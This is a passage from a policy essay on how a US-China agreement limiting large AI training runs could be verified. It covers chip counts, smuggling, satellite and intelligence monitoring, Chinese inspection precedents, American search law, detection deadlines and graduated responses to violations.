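Suppose sales records suggest that China has 3 million chips, with an error of 10 per cent either way, and China declares 2.9 million. The gap of 100,000 is well within the possible error of 300,000, so it doesn't show that China is hiding chips. But the large training run in the earlier examples used only 100,000 chips, so both countries would need much better records than they have today to find a project of that size. IFP recommends that the US Commerce Department track sales of American chips, which would provide some of those records.

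Smuggling is a large source of error in counts of China's chips because the seller's records show a buyer in another country. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but this is a rough judgment, and they give no calculation. Procurement documents provide some firmer evidence that restricted chips reach China. WireScreen counted 58 Chinese military records that mention the H100 and 17 that mention the H800, another restricted chip.

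The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, has estimated how large a hidden programme could be. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the future deal it envisages, both countries would trace existing chips through customer records and station auditors in the factories that make new ones. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Plan A*, the group considers a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that both governments act competently.

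The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At the rate of use in the earlier examples, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two days. If they were all H100s, the chips alone would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Newer chips would need less power, and China could divide them among several sites, but a project of this size would still leave a lot for satellites and informants to detect. The estimate does not account for the chance that the project is detected later.

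Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, puts the hidden share at 1.5 per cent in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He says a project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It would be slow because it would have far less computing power for research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow the fastest phase of AI progress by a factor of about 6 (range 3.5 to 8). It also says that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

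More than a decade gives intelligence services a long time to search, but it does not show when they would succeed. Syria's secret nuclear reactor gives one indication of how long detection can take. American officials said in 2008 that Syria had begun building it in 2001, and Israel bombed it in September 2007. Satellites had photographed the building, but its plain walls and roof hid its purpose. The most convincing evidence came from photographs taken inside, which Israeli agents reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer. If a hidden AI cluster also escaped recognition for six years, its operators could carry out hundreds of large runs without declaring them as required.

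### Satellites, hackers and recruited insiders

None of the nuclear treaties defined national technical means, so they left open what the term covers, which matters for cases like the Syrian photographs. In practice it covered satellites, radars and antennas that worked from outside the other country. Scher and colleagues also include "cyber" and signals collection in their definition. Read literally, their non-interference clause could stop a company from fixing a security flaw that a foreign intelligence service was using to check compliance.

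The draft limits these methods to uses consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, but governments disagree about what those principles allow in computer networks. France says that hacking into another country's systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain says no specific rule of that kind exists. China has long insisted on sovereignty over its own networks and would be very unlikely to accept American hacking as verification.

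The test-ban treaty sets a narrower boundary than MIRI's definition. During the negotiations, China resisted letting evidence from national technical means trigger inspections. The final text allows such evidence if governments respect state sovereignty when collecting it, and it refers only to technical information, which leaves out human spies. China signed that text, so it may be a more realistic starting point.

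Intercepted messages are harder to classify. An antenna in international waters that records radio signals resembles the equipment the superpowers used to follow missile tests. Reading a company's email is closer to theft, wherever the interception happens, because the messages may contain customer data and training methods. An agreement could leave interception unprotected without prohibiting it. Companies could then encrypt everything they send, and foreign agencies would read whatever they still could, much as both do now.

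### A clause for AI

A clause on these lines might read:

1. Each government may watch the other's AI data centres from space, international areas and its own territory, using its own or commercial equipment.
2. Neither government will jam, blind or damage this equipment.
3. Neither will hide the size, power supply or cooling of a large data centre, or let a company do so. Ordinary walls, roofs, security and encryption are not concealment.
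4. If a new structure blocks a view that the other side had before, the host will offer another way to check within 30 days.
5. Each government may stop foreign hackers and agents. Neither will punish anyone for reporting a suspected violation to the joint secretariat.

Suppose a Chinese company builds a roof over its cooling plant because the neighbours complain about noise. The third paragraph allows an ordinary roof, but the roof stops American analysts from counting the fans, so the fourth paragraph requires China to offer something in return. A power reading or a short visit would be enough. The INF Treaty gave the host only six hours because missiles can be driven away, but a company can't replace a large cooling plant unnoticed in a month. If China offered nothing, the United States could complain about the missing check without proving why the company built the roof.

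Jamming a satellite for even ten minutes would break the second paragraph, whether or not it hid anything. The same satellite may photograph a data centre and then a naval base, and a commander who jams it to protect the base cannot know which pictures the other government wanted. The armed forces would therefore have to leave the other country's satellites alone in peacetime, which they may resist more strongly than any rule about data centres. A fault could also cause a lost image, so a government alleging jamming would need to record the interference or compare images from other satellites.

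If an American diplomat pays an engineer in Hangzhou for company files, China may still expel the diplomat and prosecute the engineer. If the engineer instead tells the joint secretariat about an undeclared cluster, the fifth paragraph protects the engineer for making that report, but not for stealing unrelated files. MIRI's draft would go further and protect reports made directly to the American government. That might produce more reports, since engineers could reasonably fear that Chinese staff at the secretariat would expose them. But it would also give every captured agent a defence, so the fifth paragraph's narrower protection is more likely to be accepted.

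### Help for thieves and saboteurs

Critics of protected intelligence gathering can argue that the methods used to check a rival's compliance also help to steal from it. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that China's motives for stealing AI were growing. The leading models had begun to give an advantage in cyber operations, and Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available for others to test, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. AI companies also hold details of thousands of newly discovered software flaws that an attacker could use.

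AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state cyber-espionage organisations with more than 1,000 staff. While their hackers attack a company's network, other teams may recruit its employees or tamper with its equipment. An intruder who can read training logs may also be able to copy the weights or sabotage the training run. The victim cannot tell from the intrusion alone whether its purpose is verification. This is a strong argument against protecting hacking under a treaty, and therefore against MIRI's inclusion of cyber methods.

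This argument is weaker against protecting satellites, which cannot copy a model. They can help an attacker choose targets, as Syria's reactor shows. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in a few places are easier to watch, and to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A government that fears a first strike will see this as a danger. But satellites already photograph large data centres, and public databases list many of them, so a promise not to jam satellites would add little to the danger. It would add more for a military cluster that the rival had not yet found.

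### Using secret evidence in a dispute

Intelligence helps an agreement only if a government can act on it, and acting on it may reveal how the government got it. If an informant reports a hidden cluster that only 20 people know about, describing the building accurately could expose the informant. Intelligence services therefore often forbid recipients to pass on information without permission.

MIRI's draft conflicts with this practice. Its technical body must protect confidential information, but it must also give everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. An American report about a secret Chinese cluster would go straight to Beijing. Washington would probably withhold its best evidence, which is the information the technical body most needs. Beijing could also veto a challenge inspection based on such a report, because the draft requires both countries to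 approve it.

One solution is for a government to use a secret tip to find evidence it can show. A satellite operator can use an informant's report to decide where to look, and the images can then support the accusation without the report. American officials did something similar in 1993 with satellite photographs of the suspected waste sites in North Korea, which the IAEA showed to its governing board. The photographs revealed something about the satellites' abilities but did not endanger an agent. For an AI cluster, a government could submit the location, the images and an estimate of the power supply, and leave out how it first became suspicious.

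The accused country also needs some protection, because intelligence can be wrong. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited in and around the Gulf for weeks until Saudi officials searched it, with American advisers present, and found none of the chemicals. The US government refused to apologise. Chinese officials would have good reason to reject an accusation about a data centre if the Americans again asked them to trust evidence they could not see.

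The 1972 agreements gave such disputes to a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private. The commission's duties included considering ambiguous situations, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. In one case, American satellites spotted new Soviet silos in 1973, although SALT I had banned new launchers for land-based long-range missiles. Soviet officials said the silos were for launch control, and the United States accepted this in 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the silos among alleged Soviet violations.

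Private talks did not settle every case. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. The radar was still unfinished, so the delay did limited harm. A secret AI cluster could complete 24 training runs of 90 days each in the same six years, so an AI commission would need deadlines measured in weeks.

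## Whether each government would admit inspectors

A deadline for settling a dispute is of little use if the accused country refuses to admit inspectors. Neither government has said it would let the other's inspectors into its AI sites. But both have admitted foreign inspectors for other purposes, and American officials have checked Chinese companies in two ways. The inspections each government has accepted, and the pressure it was under, are better evidence of whether it would admit AI inspectors than its statements about AI.

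### The Safe AI Forum's proposal

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve Chinese, American and European researchers, comes closest to a shared view. It draws on past cooperation to assess how far the two countries could go in checking AI commitments. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, published it on 24 November.

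Shih and colleagues want governments to turn broad aims into concrete claims that someone can check. An inspector could check, for example, that a data centre performed no training run above 10²⁶ operations in March, but not that its large training runs were "responsible". The paper describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For the March claim, oversight might mean an auditor reading the company's job records, proof might mean records signed so that any alteration can be detected, and infrastructure might mean evidence from the chips, cables or power supply. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly separates institutional, software and hardware mechanisms, and adds protection for whistleblowers.

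Oversight requires a government to admit people or trust the other side's regulator. The other two approaches mostly require it to admit equipment, which may be easier to accept. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are more developed than others. They expect that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with officials and industry. Neither government has endorsed the paper.

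The two countries could start by developing verification tools together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which research rivals could share without strengthening each other's AI or exposing secrets, and concludes that verification is well suited to such cooperation.

### American inspections of Chinese auditors

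The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years China kept it out. Chinese law generally barred foreign securities regulators from conducting inspections in the country, according to Winston & Strawn (2022). Officials also cited state-secrets laws, according to DLA Piper (2022), which also describes the end of the obstruction. *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) dates the start of a decade-long stalemate to 2012, when American regulators began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms.

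US and Chinese regulators signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found its access insufficient, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act (2020), which banned trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was obstructing its inspections. The 15 firms affected had signed audit reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion. Eight months later, China signed a protocol with the PCAOB. The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three main terms: the Americans alone would choose the firms and audits to inspect, they would see complete working papers and keep what they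 needed, and they could interview anyone involved.

The PCAOB tested these promises before it accepted them. It chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect them. It picked the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. It started with five audits and later added three, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. The PCAOB (2022) reported that Chinese officials withheld and redacted nothing, arranged every interview and met both deadlines for transferring documents. In December it withdrew its finding of obstruction.

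In China's account of the same inspections, its own officials played a larger part. Its securities regulator said the Americans had received the papers through Chinese authorities, according to Futu's *A spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission answers reporters*. Orrick (2022) adds that Chinese officials took part in the interviews and that some personal data in the files had received special treatment. This is hard to reconcile with the American claim that nothing was redacted, unless inspectors could view the personal data but not take it away. The protocol did contain a "view only" procedure for sensitive information. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the protocol's text is secret, reportedly at China's request.

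The inspections found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, according to reports published in May 2023, and that November the PCAOB fined three Chinese and Hong Kong firms a total of $7.9 million. But some of the most sensitive companies had already moved beyond the inspectors' reach. Five state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced two weeks before the protocol that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

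China let American officials choose accounting files, read them and question the people who wrote them, which is encouraging for an AI agreement. But it did so when refusal carried serious consequences and a fixed deadline, and it kept its own officials in the room. Companies could also escape inspection by withdrawing, and some left New York. An AI agreement would need to prevent this by covering every large site by law. Training code is also much more valuable to a rival than accounting papers.

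### Checks on exported technology

The US Commerce Department has a longer history of visits inside mainland China. When it licenses the export of a sensitive item, its officers may visit the buyer to check that the item is there and is being used for the purpose stated in the licence. Under a 2004 understanding, they submit requests to China's commerce ministry, which arranges the visits and sends officials along.

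This let the ministry stop a check without refusing it, by not setting a date. By 2022 checks had been stalled for about two years, partly because of pandemic restrictions. On 7 October the Commerce Department announced that if a government had not allowed a check within 60 days of a request, the company to be checked would go on the Unverified List, which makes American exports to it more difficult. After another 60 days, the company could go on the Entity List, which blocks many of those exports. The department put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the same day.

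By mid-December, about ten weeks later, Chinese officials had arranged enough visits for the department to remove 25 Chinese organisations from the list. It removed 27 more in August 2023. As with the audits, an automatic penalty secured access after years of requests had failed. The penalty also gave the listed companies a reason to press their own government to allow visits.

These visits are a useful precedent for counting chips but a poor one for surprise inspections, because the ministry knows the site in advance and helps set the date. With enough notice, a company could borrow chips for the day to replace missing ones. To make better use of scarce visits, IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests first having chips answer timed signals. The delay in a chip's answer limits how far away it can be, and officials would order a video or on-site inspection if an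 answer looked wrong. American officers would still inspect equipment rather than files, so the checks provide little evidence that China would let them read a company's code.

### International inspectors in China

China has accepted international inspectors with much less pressure. Under an agreement in force since 1989, it gives the IAEA a list of civilian nuclear sites, and the agency chooses which ones to inspect. The chosen sites have included a power reactor at Qinshan and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi that uses Russian centrifuges. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a forum essay on how treaties might fail in China, notes that inspectors work alongside two Chinese nuclear agencies. Both agencies sit within Party-led ministries, but the essay describes the arrangement as a possible precedent for AI because the agencies are technically competent and outsiders check their work.

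Chemical inspections go further, because the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to declare its relevant plants. International inspectors have made hundreds of visits to China. They give 48 hours' notice for plants that handle some of the more dangerous chemicals and 120 hours for most others, and Chinese officials escort them. Beijing also has its own reason to support the system, because the inspectors confirm that Japan is destroying the large numbers of chemical weapons its forces left in China in 1945.

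Both systems apply to many countries and employ international staff, so a government can admit an inspector without appearing to submit to Washington. An AI agreement could copy this by sending inspectors from third countries to the most sensitive sites. China would find them easier to accept than American inspectors, though the United States might worry about who they answered to.

Beijing's record on nuclear weapons is much less encouraging. *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022) reviews Chinese thinking and practice on verification, using public sources. China has never published the number of its warheads. In 2020 it refused to join American and Russian arms talks, and a senior diplomat said it would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to the size of China's. The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, and American officials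 estimate that China has a little over 600. China held one round of nuclear talks with Washington in November 2023 and suspended them the following July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

A country with fewer weapons has a good military reason for this secrecy, since a rival that knew their number and location might believe it could destroy them all. China would probably apply the same reasoning to military data centres while it has fewer chips than the United States. China has accepted some military inspection when the terms were equal. A 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states limited forces within 100 kilometres of China's borders with them and let each side inspect the other's. But China was not the weaker party, and the inspectors had no access to the rest of the country.

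### Chinese views and the fear of second place

Chinese experts object less to verification than to American control of it. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a survey of Chinese commentary in May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Yuyuan Tantian, an account run by CCTV News, similarly argued in October that rules written without China would win little acceptance. It also noted that Chinese uses one word for both "safety" and "security", so negotiators may think they agree when they do not.

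Dong is more specific about what China could accept, suggesting tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong thinks the developer should not be the only party holding these records. The proposal is closer to the Safe AI Forum's proof-based approach than to placing foreign staff in a laboratory. These are experts' opinions, not government policy, but no comparable Chinese proposal for resident American inspectors has appeared.

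A limit on AI development raises a harder problem, because Chinese leaders may see an agreement that slows both countries as one that keeps the United States ahead. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

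In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) agree that China would reject a deal that left it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The obvious way to carry out that threat is to restrict trade in advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

The threatened trade restrictions would have to make racing worth less to China's leaders than an agreement. Suppose they value an unrestricted race at 50 and an agreement that keeps them second at 40. They would refuse the agreement. If trade restrictions cut the value of racing to 35, they would accept. But if they expected Chinese chipmakers to raise that value back to 45 within a few years, they would do better to keep refusing.

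Penalties changed China's behaviour on both audits and export checks, which supports Goldstein and Salib up to a point. However, those penalties secured access to companies that wanted American investors or goods. Slowing the development of a technology that Beijing considers vital is a much larger demand. China can also retaliate more effectively than it could in 2022. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and has withheld critical minerals and magnets. Amanda Hsiao writes in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that after the tariff fights of 2025, each government recognised how much the other could hurt its economy.

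Threats could also end the talks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, writes that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies last summer after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

Offering China better terms would reduce the need for threats. If the largest American run used 10²⁷ operations and the largest Chinese run 10²⁶, freezing both countries at their current levels would preserve a tenfold gap. A common ceiling of 10²⁷ would let China catch up. In the example above, that might raise the value of an agreement to China from 40 to 55, enough for China to accept without any threat. The United States would give up its lead in the size of training runs, so the idea would face strong opposition in Washington.

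### What Washington would accept

Trump's opposition to global AI rules does not rule out an agreement between two countries, because his administration has mainly objected to international bodies. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by such bodies at "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The same week, Trump promised to pioneer an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. However, that system would use AI to check other countries' laboratories, so the promise is not evidence that Trump would open American ones.

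Trump would also have to answer to conservatives. The Heritage Foundation (2026) proposed judging the September summit by whether it strengthened American leverage, made China carry out earlier commitments and avoided strategic concessions. Verification would help meet the second criterion, but critics could easily describe admitting a Chinese inspector to a California data centre as a strategic concession.

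Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so Democrats could not approve one alone. Congress could instead approve an agreement by an ordinary law, as it did with the SALT I Interim Agreement in 1972. An agreement made by the president alone would be quicker but could not give inspectors a new power to enter private buildings.

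Inspecting companies with their consent would avoid some of these difficulties, but American laboratories are cautious even with one another. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close earlier in the year to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models. The US government has also barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 through an order based on export-control law, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Inspectors would need an exemption from any similar order.

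The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies against unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a business without its consent. A judge could issue the warrant without evidence of a violation at that business if a neutral plan had selected the site. Random inspections fit this rule well, because drawing sites at random from a list of declared data centres does not target any particular company.

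Challenge inspections fit poorly with US search law. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that an owner refused. To get one, the government must show a judge probable cause, a reasonable basis to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime. If an AI agreement copied this condition, US government lawyers might have to present evidence from Chinese intelligence in court. Congress would also need to make violating the agreement a crime, because a criminal search warrant requires a suspected crime.

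The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Lawmakers could try to add large data centres, though companies would probably challenge the law. It would be safer to obtain companies' consent beforehand, for instance by making it a condition of federal contracts. AI companies would also want a protection that chemical companies have under the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets them sue the US government if an international inspector wrongly discloses their trade secrets.

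### Who would run the inspections

The Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The people who know how to test advanced models have little power over companies, while agencies with legal power often lack technical staff. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most testing experience, but all its arrangements with companies are voluntary. Its political position is also unstable. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. IFP wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year.

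China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces. Its main technical network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has no clear regulatory authority. The table gives one possible division of the work, based largely on what agencies already do.

| Task | United States | China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
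| Count chips and escort inspectors at civilian sites | Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which already hosts chemical inspectors | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which does the same | A legal duty on companies to declare chips |
| Escort inspectors at military sites | Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which hosted Russian inspectors | A unit of the armed forces | Chinese experience of bilateral nuclear inspections |
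| Test models | CAISI, with the Energy Department for nuclear risks | CnAISDA's laboratories, under the internet regulator | Power to require tests before or during training |
| Handle disputes | State Department | Foreign ministry | Technical staff and a fixed procedure |

The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, so American officials already have some experience examining a company's models under tight security. But no single office directs the work. Bessent leads the dialogue with a small staff at the Treasury, which has not traditionally had a major role in AI.

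IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups, each of which would be led by named agencies and include technical officials and companies. It adapts this structure from existing military talks on safety at sea and would introduce it in stages. Xiao would start smaller, with a designated emergency contact in each relevant agency. Those contacts could also arrange a first practice inspection at a civilian data centre, which would require both governments to decide who escorts the inspectors and who can order a reluctant company to open a server room.

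## How much certainty an agreement needs

Even a perfect practice inspection would leave doubts about the sites the inspectors had not visited. Better monitoring can reduce this doubt, but a government would still have to decide how much to accept. The physicist Allan Krass, who studied verification during the Cold War, concluded that there was no general answer to how much verification is enough. In the argument over nuclear tests, people with the same data gave opposite answers.

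### Hidden explosions and the test ban

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher examines test-ban negotiations from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration in *The Politics of Verification*. She finds that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that made a stable agreement harder to reach.

Much of that debate was about decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. In 1966 the United States exploded a small nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been without the cavity. But to hide a five-kiloton test this way, a country would need a cavity about 86 metres across, and it would have to dispose of the salt and contain the radioactive gas without anyone noticing.

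Daley, drawing on Gallagher's history, describes how opponents and supporters of a test ban used this uncertainty. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any chance of hiding a test as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to hide a test and what a country would lose if caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side based its standard on the science alone.

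Officials and experts still disagree about whether a nuclear test ban can be verified. American officials have accused China of hidden nuclear testing, but the organisation that runs the test-ban monitoring network said it had detected no matching event (The Loop, *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*). Secretary of State John Kerry called the test-ban treaty verifiable in 2014 (Mackby 2014, *The CTBT*). *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider 2025) cites a former weapons-laboratory director who warned that undetectable tests could put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Part of the disagreement is about how useful very small tests are, which no one can measure with a seismometer.

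A change of government can also change how much certainty a country requires. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American estimates of Soviet tests were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this accuracy adequate. They reasoned that one oversized test might escape notice but would bring little military benefit, while the United States would detect a series. The Reagan administration considered the same accuracy inadequate and repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

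Those accusations rested partly on a calibration error, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in an article also called *The Politics of Verification*. The hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. The US Air Force corrected for only about half the difference that the data suggested. The treaty provided for an exchange of test data that would have helped correct the error, but only after ratification. Doubts about verification were one reason the Senate had not ratified it.

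Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest in which the institutions that judged whether limits on nuclear testing could be verified also opposed further limits. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted a test ban, so their account is not neutral either. An AI agreement would face a similar problem if the agency judging whether it could be verified also wanted to train models without foreign monitoring.

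Critics of an AI agreement could already point out that the best disguise often escaped the simulated power meter for five minutes at a time, while supporters could point out that the meter usually caught such runs over a full day. Before negotiators can say which result matters, they have to decide how large a hidden run the system must detect, how quickly, and with what probability.

### Daley's feedback loop

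Daley argues that such disagreements can be self-reinforcing. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The other side is then less certain about compliance, and its domestic critics use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying.

AI could speed up this loop. Better monitoring software exposes more secrets, which gives the host more reason to withhold data and can make an agreement harder to reach. More efficient training methods also let critics point to new ways a country might cheat.

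But demands for access do not have to grow without limit. Suppose inspectors begin with 20 visits a year and later ask for ten more, then five, with each request half the size of the last. The total will never exceed 40 a year, which the host may be able to accept. If each request is as large as the one before, the total will eventually exceed any limit the host sets.

How strict these demands are depends partly on how much the other side seems to gain by cheating. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear weapons had no verification provisions of its own. In Wellen and Ford's *An Exchange on Arms Control Verification*, Christopher Ford explains that the Bush administration was comfortable with this because it expected the reductions to happen anyway and because an older treaty still provided some information. Ford would expect much stricter demands where a country had both the motive and the ability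 to cheat.

A government that expected a secret training run to bring lasting dominance would see that combination, so the loop is a serious risk for a cap on AI development. The risk is smaller for Daley's duty to declare large runs, because a country can get the same model legally by declaring the run.

Daley proposes two ways to slow the loop. One is filterability, which would reduce the secrets that monitoring exposes. The other is to test critics' claims before granting more access. The testers would agree beforehand on what the hypothetical cheater can do, disclose who pays them, have others repeat the work, and publish uncertainty ranges.

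Critics might claim that a company could hide training on 20,000 chips by constantly varying the pace of the training. A team could test this by trying it 100 times against the proposed monitors. If it succeeded twice and the disguise doubled the training time, the governments could debate whether that risk was acceptable. If it succeeded 60 times, the critics would have a strong case for more access. Some results would have to stay secret so that they couldn't be used to cheat, and both governments would need to trust the people who had seen them.

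### Detecting a violation in time

No inspector can prove that a country has no hidden chips. Arms-control officials have usually aimed for a more achievable standard. The American negotiator Paul Nitze told senators in 1988 that verification was effective if it detected a militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. According to a HuffPost commentary, Defense Secretary Robert Gates used a similar standard for New START, arguing that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating".

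The IAEA sets its detection deadlines by how quickly a country could turn diverted nuclear material into a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, within a year. An AI agreement could likewise base its deadlines on how quickly a given number of chips could complete a forbidden training run.

Suppose the agreement forbids undeclared runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a company secretly starts the 90-day, 100,000-chip run from the earlier examples. The table compares two possible procedures, using illustrative delays.

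| Step | With monthly reports | With continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Run starts | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| First signal | Day 40 | Day 3 |
| Formal challenge, after the company fails to explain | Day 54 | Day 6 |
| Inspection ends | Day 64 | Day 11 |
| Governments decide what to do | Day 85 | Day 18 |
| Share of the run completed by then | 94% | 20% |

With monthly reports, the governments seem to act five days before the run ends, which could be too late because developers save their models during training. By day 85, the company would already have a saved model trained with about 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations. It could copy a two-terabyte model in less than half an hour over a ten-gigabit connection. The safer deadline is day 29, when the run crosses the threshold, and only continuous monitoring leads to a decision before then.

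The delay before the first signal matters most. If the monthly procedure kept its other delays but produced its first signal on day 3, the governments would decide on day 48 instead of day 85. Shortening only the final decision, from 21 days to 7, would move the date to day 71. Quarterly reports would come too late for any later step to help.

When the signal comes quickly, the political decision becomes the longest delay, and it is also the hardest to predict because a government can always ask for more evidence. If the decision took 21 days under continuous monitoring, it would come on day 32, three days too late. A Carnegie Endowment (2010) discussion of nuclear disarmament raises the same problem of making enforcement reliable and timely, even among states that support disarmament.

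Larger data centres leave less time for an inspection. With 300,000 chips, the run would cross the threshold on day 10, before the inspection ended. For such sites, the agreement could require the company to pause the suspicious work as soon as it receives a formal challenge. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing 100,000 chips from day 6 to day 18 would cost about $58 million. The accuser could pay this cost if the inspection found nothing, which would discourage weak accusations.

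The drawback of acting before day 29 is that the company has not yet broken the rule and can say it planned to stop in time. The governments could avoid an argument over its intentions by telling it to either declare the run or stop below the threshold. These dates assume that the chips are at a known site. If the site is undeclared, the governments might not learn of the run until an informant came forward.

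### Responding to a violation

The table fits Daley's graduated consequences, closer inspection and loss of market access, into a possible sequence.

| What the monitors find | Response |
|---|---|
| An unexplained signal | The company explains it within three days and supplies more detailed records |
| An explanation that does not fit the records | Inspectors visit, and the company pauses the suspicious work |
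| An undeclared run in progress | The company declares the run or stops it, and receives extra inspections for a year |
| A completed forbidden run | The host seals all known copies of the model, both sides oversee tests of its dangerous abilities, and the other country suspends some market access |
| A refusal to admit inspectors | After a fixed deadline, the same loss of market access as for a completed run |

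The penalty for refusing an inspection has to be as severe as the penalty for a completed run, or a cheating government would refuse. The early steps can be mild because they still prevent most of the benefit of cheating. Once the company has copied the model, no penalty can reliably undo that. The agreement might then let the other country carry out a similar run, which would give up some restraint but reduce the pressure to abandon the whole agreement.

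Past responses have often been too slow for this purpose. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran's secret nuclear programme came to light in 2002, leading to sanctions and then the 2015 nuclear deal. But the UN Security Council took four years to impose its first sanctions, in December 2006.

Graduated responses can also fail to restore compliance. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States withheld data, stopped sending some notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia resumed participation, but Russia did not. Both countries still said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons.

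### What joint nuclear tests achieved

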